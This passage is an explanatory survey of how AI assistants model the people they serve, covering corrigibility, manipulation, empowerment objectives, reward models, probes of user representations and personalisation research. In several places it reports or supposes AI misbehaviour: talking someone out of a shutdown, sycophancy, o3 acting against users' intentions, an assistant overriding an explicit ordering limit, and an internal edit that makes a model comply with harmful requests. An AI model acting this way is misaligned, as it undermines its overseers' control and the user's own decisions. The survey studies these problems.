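| The principal says to throw away all the food in the pantry | Throw it away, without donating the tins | An unrequested good deed would be a surprise |
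| The principal asks for coffee | Check that it won't burn anyone or spill, and that nobody will mind | What hurts people, and whose coffee it is |
| The principal says to maximise profits | Ask about the timescale, the permitted methods and the side effects | Which important details the order leaves out |

All of these cases require general knowledge about people, but none requires a model of the principal's tastes. Potham and Harms also expect the AI to keep information about its particular principal. They propose comparing ways to store it, such as the conversation history, a written description, an external memory or the model's weights.

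An AI with this single goal would be only as good as its principal's orders. By the paper's standard, an AI that refuses to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust is not corrigible. Potham and Harms therefore want principals to be certified and audited, and some harmful actions to be technically limited whatever the principal says. Such limits may be sensible, but they mean safety no longer comes from corrigibility alone.

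There is also little evidence that the proposal works. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in October 2025, Harms said that essentially no empirical work had followed and that there were no benchmarks or training runs to test the idea.

Harms still supports the aim but has since found serious flaws in the case for it. The most striking is in a formula for the principal's power. The formula subtracted the value of one imagined outcome from the value of another, so an AI could raise its score by making the subtracted outcome terrible. In the subtracted outcome, the principal's actions matched their own values, as they normally do in real life, so an AI that maximised the formula would have a reason to ruin the real world. Harms now advises against using the formula.

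Harms has also become less confident in the basin of attraction. A small change to an AI's program may cause a large change in how it responds to correction, so being close to a corrigible design doesn't guarantee an easy path to one. Developers may also remove the visible signs of a flaw before they fix the flaw itself.

### What counts as manipulation

An AI that keeps its principal in charge must not manipulate the principal's decisions, but almost anything it says will influence them. At 11 p.m., an assistant could ask "Shall I make your usual coffee?" or "Coffee might keep you awake. Do you still want one?" Neither question is dishonest, but they may get different answers. Some influence is welcome, since a person who asks for philosophy lessons presumably accepts that their views may change.

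One suggestion is to have each instruction carry a certain amount of approved influence. Harms considers this promising but gives a counterexample in which a propagandist rewards AIs for instilling particular values in their principals. An AI asked to teach philosophy could use its approved influence to promote those values and collect the reward. It would stay within the permitted amount but use it in a way the person never intended. To avoid this, the AI would have to know what kind of influence the person meant to allow.

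Christiano thinks an AI can easily recognise deliberate manipulation. If it is considering an action precisely because the action would manipulate someone, it can predict that they would object. That test is less useful for an AI that has learned from experience that people agree more often when it says "your usual coffee", but has not considered why. To notice the problem, it would have to predict how the person would have answered if the question had been worded differently, and which answer they would stand by the next morning. This takes much more knowledge of the person than stopping when told, and the same knowledge would make them easier to manipulate.

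The AI has to know less if the goal is narrower. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) concentrates on AIs that respond to shutdown requests and don't try to prevent them in specified circumstances, leaving aside requirements such as never deceiving people and repairing broken safety measures. Such an AI still needs some judgement about how it influences people. If someone reaches for the off switch and the AI says "those are only old newspapers", it may be giving them a fact they need or talking them out of a shutdown.

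## Helping by keeping a person's options open

An assistant can sometimes help without working out what someone wants. If heavy boxes block a hallway, a robot can move them without knowing where the person is going. An AI can try to help in this way by increasing the person's empowerment, a measure of how much their actions can influence what happens later.

### Measuring options in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed the measure in 2005. It is based on mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

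I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

Here A is the person's action and S is the situation some time later. H(S) is the uncertainty about S, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once A is known. If n situations are equally likely, the uncertainty is log₂ n bits.

Suppose someone picks one of four rooms at random and always reaches the room they pick. The uncertainty about where they end up is 2 bits before we know their choice and 0 afterwards, so the mutual information is 2 bits. If a locked door leaves only two rooms to choose from, it falls to 1 bit. If a robot carries the person to one of the four rooms at random whatever they choose, knowing their choice doesn't reduce the 2 bits of uncertainty, so the mutual information is 0. The measure therefore captures the person's influence over where they end up, and variety in the outcomes doesn't raise it on its own.

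Empowerment in the original sense uses whatever mix of actions makes the mutual information largest, so it depends only on what the person could do. Effective empowerment uses the mix of actions the person takes. Someone who goes to the kitchen 97% of the time and to each of the other three rooms 1% of the time has 2 bits of empowerment but only about 0.24 bits of effective empowerment.

### Clearing a path

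In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) trained assistants by adding a person's empowerment, multiplied by a chosen weight, to any other reward the assistant received. They first tested this in a simulated grid where heavy blocks trapped a person who was trying to reach a goal. The assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see the goal. It estimated empowerment by simulating 1,000 random sequences of moves and taking the logarithm of the number of different situations they led to. This required knowing which moves the person could make, but the assistant learned nothing from the moves the person chose.

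The researchers compared this with an assistant that inferred the goal from the person's moves. The table shows the results from 100 trials in which blocks surrounded the person in the middle of the grid.

| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% | 2.57 |
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
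| Inferred the goal, with every square a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increased empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on top of the person's true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence, and neither made progress. The empowerment assistant avoided this but took longer, because it cleared space in directions the person didn't want to go.

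Twenty people then played Lunar Lander with a program that could override their controls. Computing empowerment was too slow for this game, so the program simulated ten random flights from each position and measured how widely their end points varied. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with this program and 17% with a version that lacked the empowerment bonus. They also agreed more strongly that the program with the bonus made parts of the task easier. Their sense of control was higher on average with it, but the difference wasn't significant after a correction for the number of questions.

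The study doesn't show that empowerment can replace knowledge of the goal. Both versions of the program earned reward during training for landing in the right place. Neither could see where that was, but both had reason to infer it from a record of the player's last 20 actions. The empowerment bonus mostly taught the program to keep the craft slow and stable.

### Learning what follows from an action

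Simulating random moves becomes impractical when there are many possible situations. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) instead estimated effective empowerment from experience. Their method, Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), trains one predictor of future situations that uses the person's latest action and another that ignores it. When the first predicts much better, the action has made a large difference. ESR rewards the assistant for bringing about situations where the person's actions often make a large difference, both now and later.

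ESR uses behaviour to learn which futures tend to follow each of the person's actions. It doesn't estimate how much the person values those futures, but it has to see the actions, which may be difficult outside a simulation.

With two blocks in the grid, ESR eventually did about as well as AvE but learned more slowly. With more blocks, ESR did much better, while AvE did worse than an assistant that moved at random. The researchers also tested ESR in three Overcooked kitchens, where the simulated cook was a program trained to imitate people. The table gives average scores.

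| Kitchen | ESR | Inferring the cook's reward | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In the ring-shaped kitchen, the ESR assistant learned to wait for the cook to put an onion in a pot, then add another to the same pot, even though a different pot was nearly full. This made the cook's choice of pot matter more. No real people took part in these experiments.

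### When empowerment guarantees reward

Myers and colleagues also prove a link between effective empowerment and how well people achieve their goals:

√E ≤ (β/e) J

E is the person's total effective empowerment over time, β is how reliably they choose better actions, e is about 2.72, and J is the reward they can expect, averaged over everything they might want. Rearranging gives J ≥ (e/β)√E, so increasing empowerment raises the minimum average reward. The proof makes these assumptions:

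- The person's reward function is drawn uniformly at random, so no situation is more likely than any other to be one they value.
- The person is Boltzmann-rational, given how the assistant really behaves.
- Every situation can eventually be reached.
- Rewards far in the future count almost as much as immediate ones.

The assistant can increase E without knowing β, although the size of the guarantee depends on β. The theorem guarantees nothing for any particular person, because J is an average over possible goals. It also gives only a lower limit on J, so an assistant could raise E without raising J.

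The argument depends mostly on the assumption about goals, under which a person is as likely to want to stand in the broom cupboard as to be in the kitchen. Myers and colleagues say that their argument also works for other distributions of goals if it is corrected to favour the situations people are more likely to want. An assistant could make that correction only if it knew something about what people want.

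Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, provide some evidence that the link holds more widely. They measured the effective empowerment of language-model agents, not of the agents' users, and found that agents with more of it earned more reward on average. In two of the tests, a grid and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, they picked the goals at random, which is close to what the theorem assumes. The correlation also appeared in web-browsing and tool-use tasks, where goals are less uniform.

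### Writing only what is obvious

A person whose next action is completely predictable has no effective empowerment, because seeing that action gives no new information about the future. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to decide when a coding assistant should stop writing. The assistant learns to complete the predictable parts of a program and leave the next real decision to the programmer.

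Each training example starts with a finished program cut at a random point. A language model estimates the probability of each following piece of text. These probabilities are multiplied together, and the example keeps the longest continuation whose product stays above a threshold. For example, if the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.5, the running products are 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.43. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant learns to write the first three pieces and stop.

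The method uses the language model in place of knowledge of how the programmer behaves. The model estimates what a typical author would write next, and the method assumes that this programmer would write the same. Even the training programs, attempts at 4,138 competition problems, came from the language model Gemma rather than from people. Gemma also played the programmer in the main simulation. With a small Llama model trained this way as its assistant, Gemma succeeded more than twice as often as with the best alternative. The method also had a higher success rate than the alternatives when a larger Llama model played the programmer.

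Eighteen people then tried two assistants without knowing which was which. One was trained to empower them, with a looser threshold of about 0.06, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to short suggestions.

| | Trained to empower | Untrained, 20-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would most enjoy using it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
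| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The preference was statistically significant (p = 0.015), but people didn't rate the trained assistant's suggestions as significantly more relevant. They also accepted fewer of them, about 17 each compared with 21. They may have preferred the trained assistant because it interrupted them less. Because the other assistant had no training at all, the study can't show how much of the benefit came from stopping at decisions and how much from training on similar programs. In the simulations, however, assistants trained on continuations of fixed or random length did worse.

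### When more options don't help

People often want one thing done, and doing it usually closes off other options. A spacecraft that has landed can no longer land anywhere else. When Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight in the game Lunar Lander, the program overrode the player and hovered. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family deciding to have a child, which leaves them fewer places to go on holiday. An assistant that maximized only the number of options would try to talk them out of having the child.

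People sometimes want fewer options. Suppose the tea drinker, who keeps drinking coffee at night, asks the assistant to lock the coffee away after nine. This reduces the choice of drinks from two to one, or from 1 bit to 0. An assistant that tries to keep options open might still agree if it looked far enough ahead, because someone who has slept well can do more the next day. But it would agree only for the sake of those later options, and would refuse if a tired person could do just as much.

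Some useless options add nothing to a person's empowerment. In an example from Du and colleagues, a robot operates four doors. One is too small for the person, and another leads to the same place as a third, so opening either adds nothing. But an option that is useless because nobody wants it still counts, so a bottle of bleach on the drinks shelf would count as one more drink. Similarly, a lamp that can show 16 colours gives its owner 4 bits of influence, while a switch that turns the heating on or off gives 1. If both broke in winter and an assistant that maximises empowerment could repair only one, it would repair the lamp.

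A longer horizon can rule out some harmful options, since a person who has drunk bleach can do very little afterwards. It doesn't help with harms that leave someone's abilities intact, such as sending a cruel message to a friend. The assistant needs a fact about values to treat that message as worse than a kind one.

### Options taken from other people

Keeping one person's options open can also reduce someone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant that served only the user, in 5-by-5 grids with walls and movable boxes. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander's effective empowerment was lower than with an assistant that acted at random. The table shows how often this happened in 100 random layouts for each set of abilities.

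| What the assistant could do | Trained to increase the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Empowerment was the safer objective when the assistant was powerful. The differences in the first two rows could be due to chance. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to stop them. The empowerment calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it gave the assistant less reason to freeze the bystander.

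The assistant also did harm by not acting. In one layout, the bystander started trapped behind a box in a corner. The assistant could have moved the box but never did, because the user's goal never appeared in that corner.

One remedy is to have the assistant increase the sum of both people's empowerment. This raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered them, and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user earned significantly less reward, and someone still has to choose how much weight to give each person.

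*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes a formula that favours the person with less power. In its simplest form, it scores a group as −log₂ Σ 2^(−I), where I is each person's power in bits. Two people with 2 bits each score 1. If one has 3 bits and the other has 1, the total is the same, but the score falls to 0.68. An assistant using this formula therefore has less reason to take options from a bystander who has few. The formula reflects a judgement about fairness that the assistant doesn't learn from the people concerned.

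### A fixed assumption about preferences

These methods don't need to infer an individual's goal, but they still rely on an assumption about what people want. Suppose someone can reach only their bedroom and bathroom, and a robot has time either to unlock a corridor with two storerooms or to repair the jammed kitchen door. Unlocking the corridor would give the person access to four rooms, or 2 bits of empowerment, while repairing the door would give them access to three, or 1.58 bits. A robot that maximises empowerment would therefore unlock the corridor, regardless of which room the person is likely to want. If they are equally likely to want any of the five rooms, this is the better choice, because they could reach the room they want 80% of the time instead of 60%. But if there is a 60% chance that they want the kitchen and a 10% chance for each other room, they could reach the room they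 want only 40% of the time with the corridor unlocked, compared with 80% if the robot repaired the kitchen door.

Heitzig and Potham make this assumption explicit. They define a person's power as log₂ Σ C², where C is the discounted probability that the person would achieve a given goal if they had it, and the sum covers a list of possible goals. Two goals that someone can achieve for certain give 1 bit. If the person can only choose between two coin tosses, each leading to one of two different goals, the sum is 4 × 0.25 = 1, which gives 0 bits, so unreliable options count for less. Every goal on the list has equal weight, so if the list includes all 16 colours of the lamp, the lamp again matters more than the heating. Heitzig and Potham suggest deriving the list from what language models have learned about human goals in general, so that the robot needs no data about a particular person's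 goals.

The robot would still need to know how people behave when they have a given goal, because an option is worth little to someone who would never manage to use it. An earlier version of the proposal, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), includes in its model of the person how often they act out of habit, what those habits are, how reliably they choose when they do think, and what they expect other people to do. Behavioural models try to capture these same features.

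Misreading someone's behaviour can't make a fixed assumption worse. The swapped tins that left an AI 98% sure of the wrong drink would have no effect on an assistant that kept both drinks within reach. But a fixed assumption also can't improve with good evidence. In the example with the five rooms, if the other rooms remain equally likely, repairing the kitchen door becomes the better choice once the chance that the person wants the kitchen exceeds one third. Hearing the person say "I'm hungry" would probably raise the chance above that. Du and colleagues suggest combining goal inference with empowerment, which could have helped in their own experiment. When the goal-inferring assistant had put a block on the goal and the person stood waiting beside it, switching to empowerment would have made the assistant move the block away.

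## What language-model assistants represent about their users

A language-model assistant can respond to "I'm hungry" by suggesting the kitchen because it has learned from text that hungry people look for food. Nobody has given it a list of rooms with the probability that the user wants to go to each one. No engineer wrote down its assumptions about people either, so researchers infer them from how developers train these models and from tests on the finished systems.

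### The raters behind the reward model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes how developers usually train assistants. They first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, then to imitate example answers written by people. Next, human raters compare pairs of answers to the same request, and the developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a program that scores answers. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. A penalty keeps the language model close to its earlier version, because it might otherwise exploit flaws in the reward model.

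The reward model depends on an assumption about how raters choose:

P(rater prefers y₁ to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂)))

Here x is the request, y₁ and y₂ are the answers, and r is the score. This is the Boltzmann rule with two options and β = 1, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One answer is "Jacob Zuma", and the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The rater preferred the second, but this comparison alone can't show whether they valued the name or the warning.

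The formula has no term for who is asking. Suppose two-thirds of raters give short answers a reward 2 higher than long ones, and the rest do the reverse. The first group chooses the short answer 88% of the time and the second group 12%, so together they choose it 63% of the time. The reward model fits this with a difference of 0.52, a mild preference for short answers that none of the raters has. If the two groups were the same size, the difference would be zero, and the reward model would not help either group. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) compares the usual method to assuming a single user with the average preference.

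A reward model can still respond to differences between users that show up in the conversation, because the conversation is part of its input. It can learn that raters prefer simple explanations when a request reads as though a child wrote it. But it can't distinguish a tea drinker from a coffee drinker when both type "get me a drink".

The language model itself learns about a much wider range of people from text, because guessing who is writing helps it predict what they will write next. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, give the example of a user who mentions the Eiffel Tower and later asks for the exchange rate with the dollar. The model infers that the user is French and gives the rate for the euro. They argue that preference training also encourages such inferences, because answers tailored to the person judging them score higher.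 The two kinds of training can conflict, so a model may infer that a user likes long answers and still write a short one because short answers scored better with the raters.

### Looking for an estimate of the user

Researchers look for a model's inferences about its user with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a fact about the user from the numbers inside the model. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) used probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from an open chatbot. They displayed the results beside the chat, where users could change them. Users appreciated the display, and it helped them notice biased answers.

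It is less clear whether the probes found a model of the user. Viegas (2024), one of the researchers, raised this problem in a talk. If someone types "I own a Rolls-Royce", a probe predicts that they are wealthy, but it may only be detecting a property of the words.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested this by training a classifier on short sequences of text from the conversations, without access to the chatbot's internal state. The classifier was 92% to 98% accurate, compared with 94% to 98% for the probes. The conversations came from role-play designed to reveal the attribute, so the wording largely revealed it. Garg concludes that the probes' accuracy neither establishes nor rules out an internal model of the user.

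Ordinary conversations reveal less. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* asked Kimi K2.6, a 2026 reasoning model, to guess facts about users from their conversations. The table shows F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and penalise both false alarms and misses.

| Fact about the user | Kimi K2.6 | Always guessing the commonest group |
|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 |
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 |
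| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 |
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 |

*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) also found that probes on two other models beat this kind of guessing in some later layers, with one exception. A model can therefore contain information that its direct answers might not reveal.

Choi and colleagues distinguish what is true of a user from what the model assumes. They ask the model follow-up questions whose answers reveal the assumption, such as where the user can renew a driving licence. They then train a second language model, the decoder, to read the assumption from the first model's internal state. In real conversations, the decoder matched users' stated gender 61% of the time, while asking the model directly matched it 56% of the time. The decoder matched the gender implied by the model's own answers 73% of the time, so its estimates can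 predict the assistant's behaviour more reliably than they describe the user.

### What happens when the estimate changes

A probe can read information that has no effect on the answers, so researchers also change the information and see what the model does.

*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) compared pairs of conversations that differed only in small hints about the user, such as a mention of the holiday Kwanzaa. Each conversation ended with a request for five films. In each of five models, the hints significantly changed the recommendations in four to seven of the nine conditions. Hints that the user was Black or a child had an effect in every model, but hints that the user was white had no effect in any model.

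The hints also changed the models' internal state, and in the conditions with strong effects, larger internal changes accompanied larger shifts in the recommended films. Removing the internal change as the model wrote could suppress the shift. This often worked better than telling the model to ignore demographics, which sometimes made the recommendations more stereotyped. But removing one hint's effect without disturbing another's worked only for some models and attributes.

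Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, directly edited a model's estimate of its user. They first asked the model multiple-choice questions about the user of a conversation, covering 13 attributes from income to intent. They then compressed the model's internal state into 128 numbers and trained the compression until a second copy of the model, which received these numbers but not the conversation, gave the same answers. The numbers therefore had to contain the information the model used to answer questions about the user.

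In Llama-3.1-8B, editing the numbers changed 78% of the answers about the chosen attribute. The same kind of edit to the full internal state changed 21%, and a random edit changed 13%. Editing the numbers also changed 37% of the answers about other attributes, so the method is fairly imprecise. Its advantage over editing the full state was smaller in the two other models.

Those figures concern answers about the user, but a test with harmful requests shows an effect on what the assistant does. Llama refused 98% of the requests at first, but 62% of the same requests after an edit that made the user seem well-intentioned. Changing the user's apparent gender had about as little effect as a random edit.

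The estimates were also crude. In all three models, the direction that separated hostile users from friendly ones was nearly the same as the direction that separated people who distrust AI from people who trust it. If the models use this direction as Holmov and colleagues suspect, they may treat someone who is merely sceptical of AI partly as if that person had bad intentions.

Averaging all the users' numbers gives a kind of default user, which plays a role similar to the prior in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In these models, the default was a middle-income European man with no strong politics or emotions and no bad intentions, though the models had high confidence only about the intentions. This might explain why hints that a user was white had no effect on film recommendations, since they would have added little information to the default.

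How researchers introduce the user affects what they find. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) trained probes on users' introductions of themselves. Holmov and colleagues trained similar probes on conversations that began with a planted cue. Their probes scored 0.99 out of 1 on other conversations of that kind, but only 0.43 at recovering what Llama inferred from natural conversations. Tests with planted cues may therefore reveal little about the estimates models form in everyday use.

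All these editing experiments used fairly small models. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *User awareness in frontier models*, varied the user identity given to newer and larger ones, including Claude Sonnet 5. Some coding tools give the model the user's email address, so the researchers supplied 280 identities this way, usually with a name and a job. The tasks, such as estimating the model's own chance of solving a hard problem, had nothing to do with the identity.

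When the user was a well-known AI researcher, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said. When the user was Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, its confidence dropped by 5.0 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious. In a comparison of 24 models from six families, her name lowered that confidence in 22, significantly in 16. These effects are small, but users would rarely learn of them from Claude's visible reasoning, which mentioned the user in under 1% of trials.

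Assistants form estimates of their users, and these estimates can change the answers they give. Researchers have mostly measured broad attributes, such as age, gender and intent, which are little help in predicting whether a particular person wants tea or coffee.

### Individual tastes as a few weights

Personalised reward models deal with individual tastes more directly. *LoRe*, from 2025, and several related methods give each user u a separate score:

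r_u(x, y) = w_u1 r₁(x, y) + w_u2 r₂(x, y) + … + w_uK r_K(x, y)

Everyone shares the K base scores r₁ to r_K, and users differ only in their weights. Suppose one base score measures brevity and another formality. A short, casual answer scores 1 for brevity and 0 for formality, and a long, formal one scores 0 and 1. Someone with weights of 2 for brevity and 0 for formality chooses the short answer 88% of the time, while someone with weights of 1 and 1 chooses each answer half the time. Because the base scores stay fixed, *LoRe* (2025) needs to estimate only K weights for a new user, which it does from a few examples. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) uses the same formula and learns the base scores from requests whose answers several people have compared.

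The number of base scores, K, is far smaller than the number of users, so these models describe each person very compactly. But the methods assume that a few dimensions are enough, and a good fit to one set of comparisons doesn't show that the same dimensions would work elsewhere. If a user's taste isn't a mixture of the base scores, their choices will look erratic under the model, like those of the customer who ordered a medium coffee to fit a cup holder.

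The dimensions don't have to correspond to tastes that anyone could name. If we replace brevity and formality with their sum and difference, and adjust everyone's weights to match, every score stays the same. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) tries to make the dimensions easier to interpret by separating what users have in common from how they differ.

Checking whether an answer suits someone is also hard. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) trained several small reward models to predict how people would rate personalised answers. The models' scores correlated only weakly with the human ratings, at about 0.3, and stronger language models such as GPT-5.4 did about as well when used as judges. Even trained raters agreed with each other only moderately. They were judging on someone else's behalf, and the paper suggests the user should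 ideally be the judge.

### Profiles that an assistant keeps

An assistant can also keep written notes about a user, which are easier to read and correct than weights but can still be wrong. Kim, Islam and Goel, in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026* (edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), describe SAMI, a program that has suggested contacts to more than 11,000 users of an online degree course. In their example, a student writes that they work in Atlanta but were born in Seoul. SAMI records Seoul as the student's current location and uses it to recommend people. Users often asked for corrections because SAMI had misread them or their circumstances had changed. The researchers' remedy is a component that traces the mistake, corrects the record and explains the change to the user.

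A profile can affect a model without giving it much information about the person's tastes. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) studied a recommendation system that works from written profiles. Editing a profile shifted the model's internal state smoothly. But when the researchers grouped 1,500 users by internal state, the groups reflected the wording of the profiles and matched the users' favourite genres no better than chance. An assistant's response to a profile is therefore weak evidence that it has understood the person. The result doesn't show that the recommendations were bad, since genre is only one part of taste.

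Accurate profiles also carry a different risk: sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Choi and colleagues point out that an accurate model of a user can help an assistant earn a higher score honestly, by making an answer more useful, or dishonestly, by exploiting what the user doesn't know. Suppose an assistant's notes record that the tea drinker thinks coffee never keeps them awake. The assistant could use this to explain why they have been sleeping badly, or to agree with them and get a better rating. A more accurate note would help it do either. Choi and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, asking whether a fully informed user would endorse how the assistant has adapted to them.

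### Working out what a request leaves out

An assistant can ask the user for information instead of keeping a profile. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 25 models ask when a request lacks crucial information. A model loses four of ten points if it asks about something other than the most critical gap, so the scoring roughly follows the value of information described earlier. Across this and five other behaviours that support people's control over their lives, the models did poorly to moderately well.

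Language models wrote the test requests and scored the answers, so the results depend partly on the judgement of systems like the ones being tested. Sturgeon and colleagues also accept that some experienced users would rather get a good guess immediately than answer a question. A low score can therefore reflect a reasonable choice for those users.

Another test gave models a simulated user with a very unusual stated preference, such as caring more about palindromes than about money. The model could follow this preference or steer the user towards the more conventional choice. Anthropic's models supported users' control most overall but did worst on this test. A model that steers the user away from a stated preference has the information it needs, but it may be giving too much weight to what most people want.

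These tests score only the assistant's reply. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle, 2026) instead has the model write the user's next message, to test whether it anticipates how the person will respond. After bringing someone coffee at eleven at night, an assistant might predict "thanks" or a complaint about sleep.

### What developers tell models to consider

Developers also publish rules about what a model should take into account. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to consider people's underlying goals and unstated standards, respect decisions that are theirs to make, and care about their long-term well-being. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI similarly asks models to look beyond the literal wording to the intent, the context and plausible unstated goals. It also asks models that work on their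 own to keep to an agreed scope, which covers acceptable side effects and when to stop and ask.

If someone asks for coffee at eleven at night, Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents both make it relevant whether the person is trying to stay awake. Anthropic's also makes their sleep and their right to ignore advice about it relevant, and these can conflict. OpenAI's rules on scope matter more if the kitchen has run out of coffee and the assistant could order some with the person's credit card. The assistant then needs to know what the person has authorised, which requires knowing much less about them than how they weigh sleep against work.

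### Failures that more knowledge might not prevent

A model can exceed what the user has authorised because it misunderstands the limit, or because it understands the limit and acts against it. In METR's programming tasks, for example, o3 understood users' intentions and acted against them. In the first case the model needs to know more about its permissions, and in the second it may already know enough. Knowing more about the user's tastes, beliefs or plans would not obviously fix either problem.

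Knowing a user better could even make an assistant follow them less reliably, if it treats their limits only as evidence of what they want. In the off-switch game, the surer a robot is of its plan, the more reliable a person must be for the robot to wait for their decision. Suppose someone has told their assistant not to order from a delivery app. While the assistant knows them only slightly, it has a reason to obey, since it can't tell whether they would like the tea it might order. After years of studying them, it may be almost certain that they would love the tea, and order it anyway.

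## Whether a model of the whole person is needed

An assistant that can only order tea needs a few facts about its principal, but many tasks are less contained. Suppose the tea drinker inherits a house from an aunt and tells an AI, "deal with the house for me". The case that this AI needs a whole-person model, one that predicts the tea drinker's judgements across all areas of life, has four premises:

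1. Open-ended tasks touch nearly everything a person cares about. The house involves money, childhood memories, and a cousin who still lives there.
2. People's expressed wishes differ from their considered ones. In the week of the funeral the tea drinker says "get the best price", and by spring they may be ashamed of having put the cousin out.
3. To predict what they would endorse on reflection, the AI needs a model of how they think, including which arguments move them and what they tend to regret.
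4. Their thinking could draw on any part of their life, so a partial model could miss the thing that decides the matter.

It is hard to dispute that such tasks involve most areas of a person's life, or that people say things they later take back. The argument is weaker where it assumes that the AI must predict the person's careful thinking, since the tea drinker can do that thinking and the AI can ask for the result.

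Asking "Does your cousin have somewhere else to live?" takes a minute, and the answer could change what the AI does. An answer given in the week of the funeral may be as hasty as the original order, but the AI can ask again a month later. The AI can think of the question without a model of this person, because it needs only the general knowledge that relatives sometimes live in a house someone else inherits.

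The tea drinker can also limit the task. If they ask only for three valuations and a repaired roof, the AI doesn't have to decide anything about the cousin, but the tea drinker has more to do themselves.

They can also revise their order, as long as the AI hasn't done anything irreversible. Suppose selling the house is worth 10 if they would endorse the sale on reflection and −20 if they wouldn't, and keeping it is worth 0. The AI thinks there is an 80% chance they would endorse it. Waiting a year for them to decide reduces the value of the result by 1.

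- Selling now: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4
- Waiting for the person's decision: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 − 1 = 7
- Acting now on a perfect prediction: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

A perfect model of the person is worth only 1 more than waiting, which is the value lost by waiting. This assumes that a year is long enough for the tea drinker to reach a considered view. But if the only buyer's offer expired tonight and nobody could reach the tea drinker, the AI would have to choose between selling and keeping, and a perfect model would be worth 4. The case for a whole-person model is therefore strongest when a decision is irreversible and the person can't answer in time.

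### Narrow and ambitious value learning

Christiano considers an extreme version of this situation in *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an essay on the website Arbital. An AI that does ambitious value learning works out what someone wants over the very long term. If the person died tomorrow, it could keep pursuing their goals. While they were alive, it might spend months or years on aims quite different from theirs because it expected those aims to serve them better.

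An AI that does narrow value learning works out what the person is trying to do now. For example, it learns that they want an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or that they want to fix a bug without introducing new ones. It can correct their mistakes, but only those they would recognise as mistakes.

Christiano thinks the ambitious aim is very hard. People give inconsistent answers even to simple questions, such as how to balance their own welfare against other people's, and he doubts there is always a single thing a person wants. The AI would also have to extend their preferences to technologies nobody has foreseen. He considers it unclear how to do this even with unlimited computing power.

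The obvious objection to the narrow aim is that a very capable AI could make much better long-term plans than people can, and an AI that only helps with their current aims would seem to waste this ability. Christiano gives several reasons to expect more from it:

- People have clear intermediate goals, such as gaining resources, understanding the world better and staying in control of their AI systems. An AI could pursue these with all its ability and leave the person to decide what the resources are for.
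- An AI can help someone deliberate without predicting their conclusion. It can point out a forgotten fact or a slip in reasoning, because such errors conflict with what the person is trying to do at that moment.
- People with good AI assistants may be able to make and carry out sophisticated plans themselves, so help with short-term goals might be enough.

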